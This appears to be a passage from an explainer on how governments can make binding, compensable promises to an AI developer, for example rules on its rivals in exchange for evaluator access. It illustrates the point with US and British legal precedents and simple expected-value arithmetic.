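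How the government makes the promise matters even more. If it promises only to propose a bill once the trigger fires, and the bill has a 30% chance of passing, the promise is worth 14.4 to the developer (0.30 × 48). If the legislature instead enacts the rules and the trigger now, with a 15% chance of repealing them before the trigger fires, the promise is worth 40.8 (0.85 × 48). Only the second promise is worth at least 25 to the developer.

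### What a government can lawfully promise

Congress can pass a law that takes effect only when a stated event happens. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president end duty-free imports of goods such as sugar and coffee if he found that the exporting country's own tariffs were unfair. But a government official has to make the final finding. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the others, so a private panel probably couldn't impose rules on a developer's rivals. It could advise an agency, which would have to accept the advice or explain why not by a deadline. Congress could stop the rules later only by passing another law, because the Court ruled in 1983 that a vote of one house isn't enough.

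A later Congress can repeal the rules, whatever the earlier one promised. A president can revoke an executive order even more easily, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A contract can require the government to compensate the developer for such changes, though it can't prevent them. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators persuaded healthy lenders to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset as capital. Congress ended that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but the government had to compensate the lenders for breaking its promise. A developer should ask for a term stating that the government bears the cost of any change in the law.

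Promises of money also depend on Congress. Federal officials generally can't commit funds it hasn't provided, so an unlimited indemnity needs its own statute, as the nuclear scheme had. Under the Affordable Care Act, the government promised to share the losses of health insurers that set their premiums too low in the first three years. Congress later blocked most of the money. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government still owed about $12 billion, because Congress had never repealed the promise.

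The British Parliament is freer still, since no Parliament can bind the next. British courts have also refused to enforce some promises by ministers. During the First World War, British officials promised the owners of a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave port if it brought an approved cargo, but then refused to let it go. In 1921 a judge held that the government couldn't use a contract to limit its future freedom to act for the welfare of the state. Ordinary commercial contracts still bind the government, so a developer can rely much more on a promise to buy computing power than on a promise about future safety rules.

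Even a developer that wins damages may not get what it bargained for. The US Department of Energy signed contracts to start removing used fuel from nuclear plants by 31 January 1998 and missed the date. Courts have since made the government pay the plants' owners billions of dollars, but the fuel is still at the plants. A developer that gave evaluators access in return for rules on its rivals could likewise end up with some compensation but no rules.
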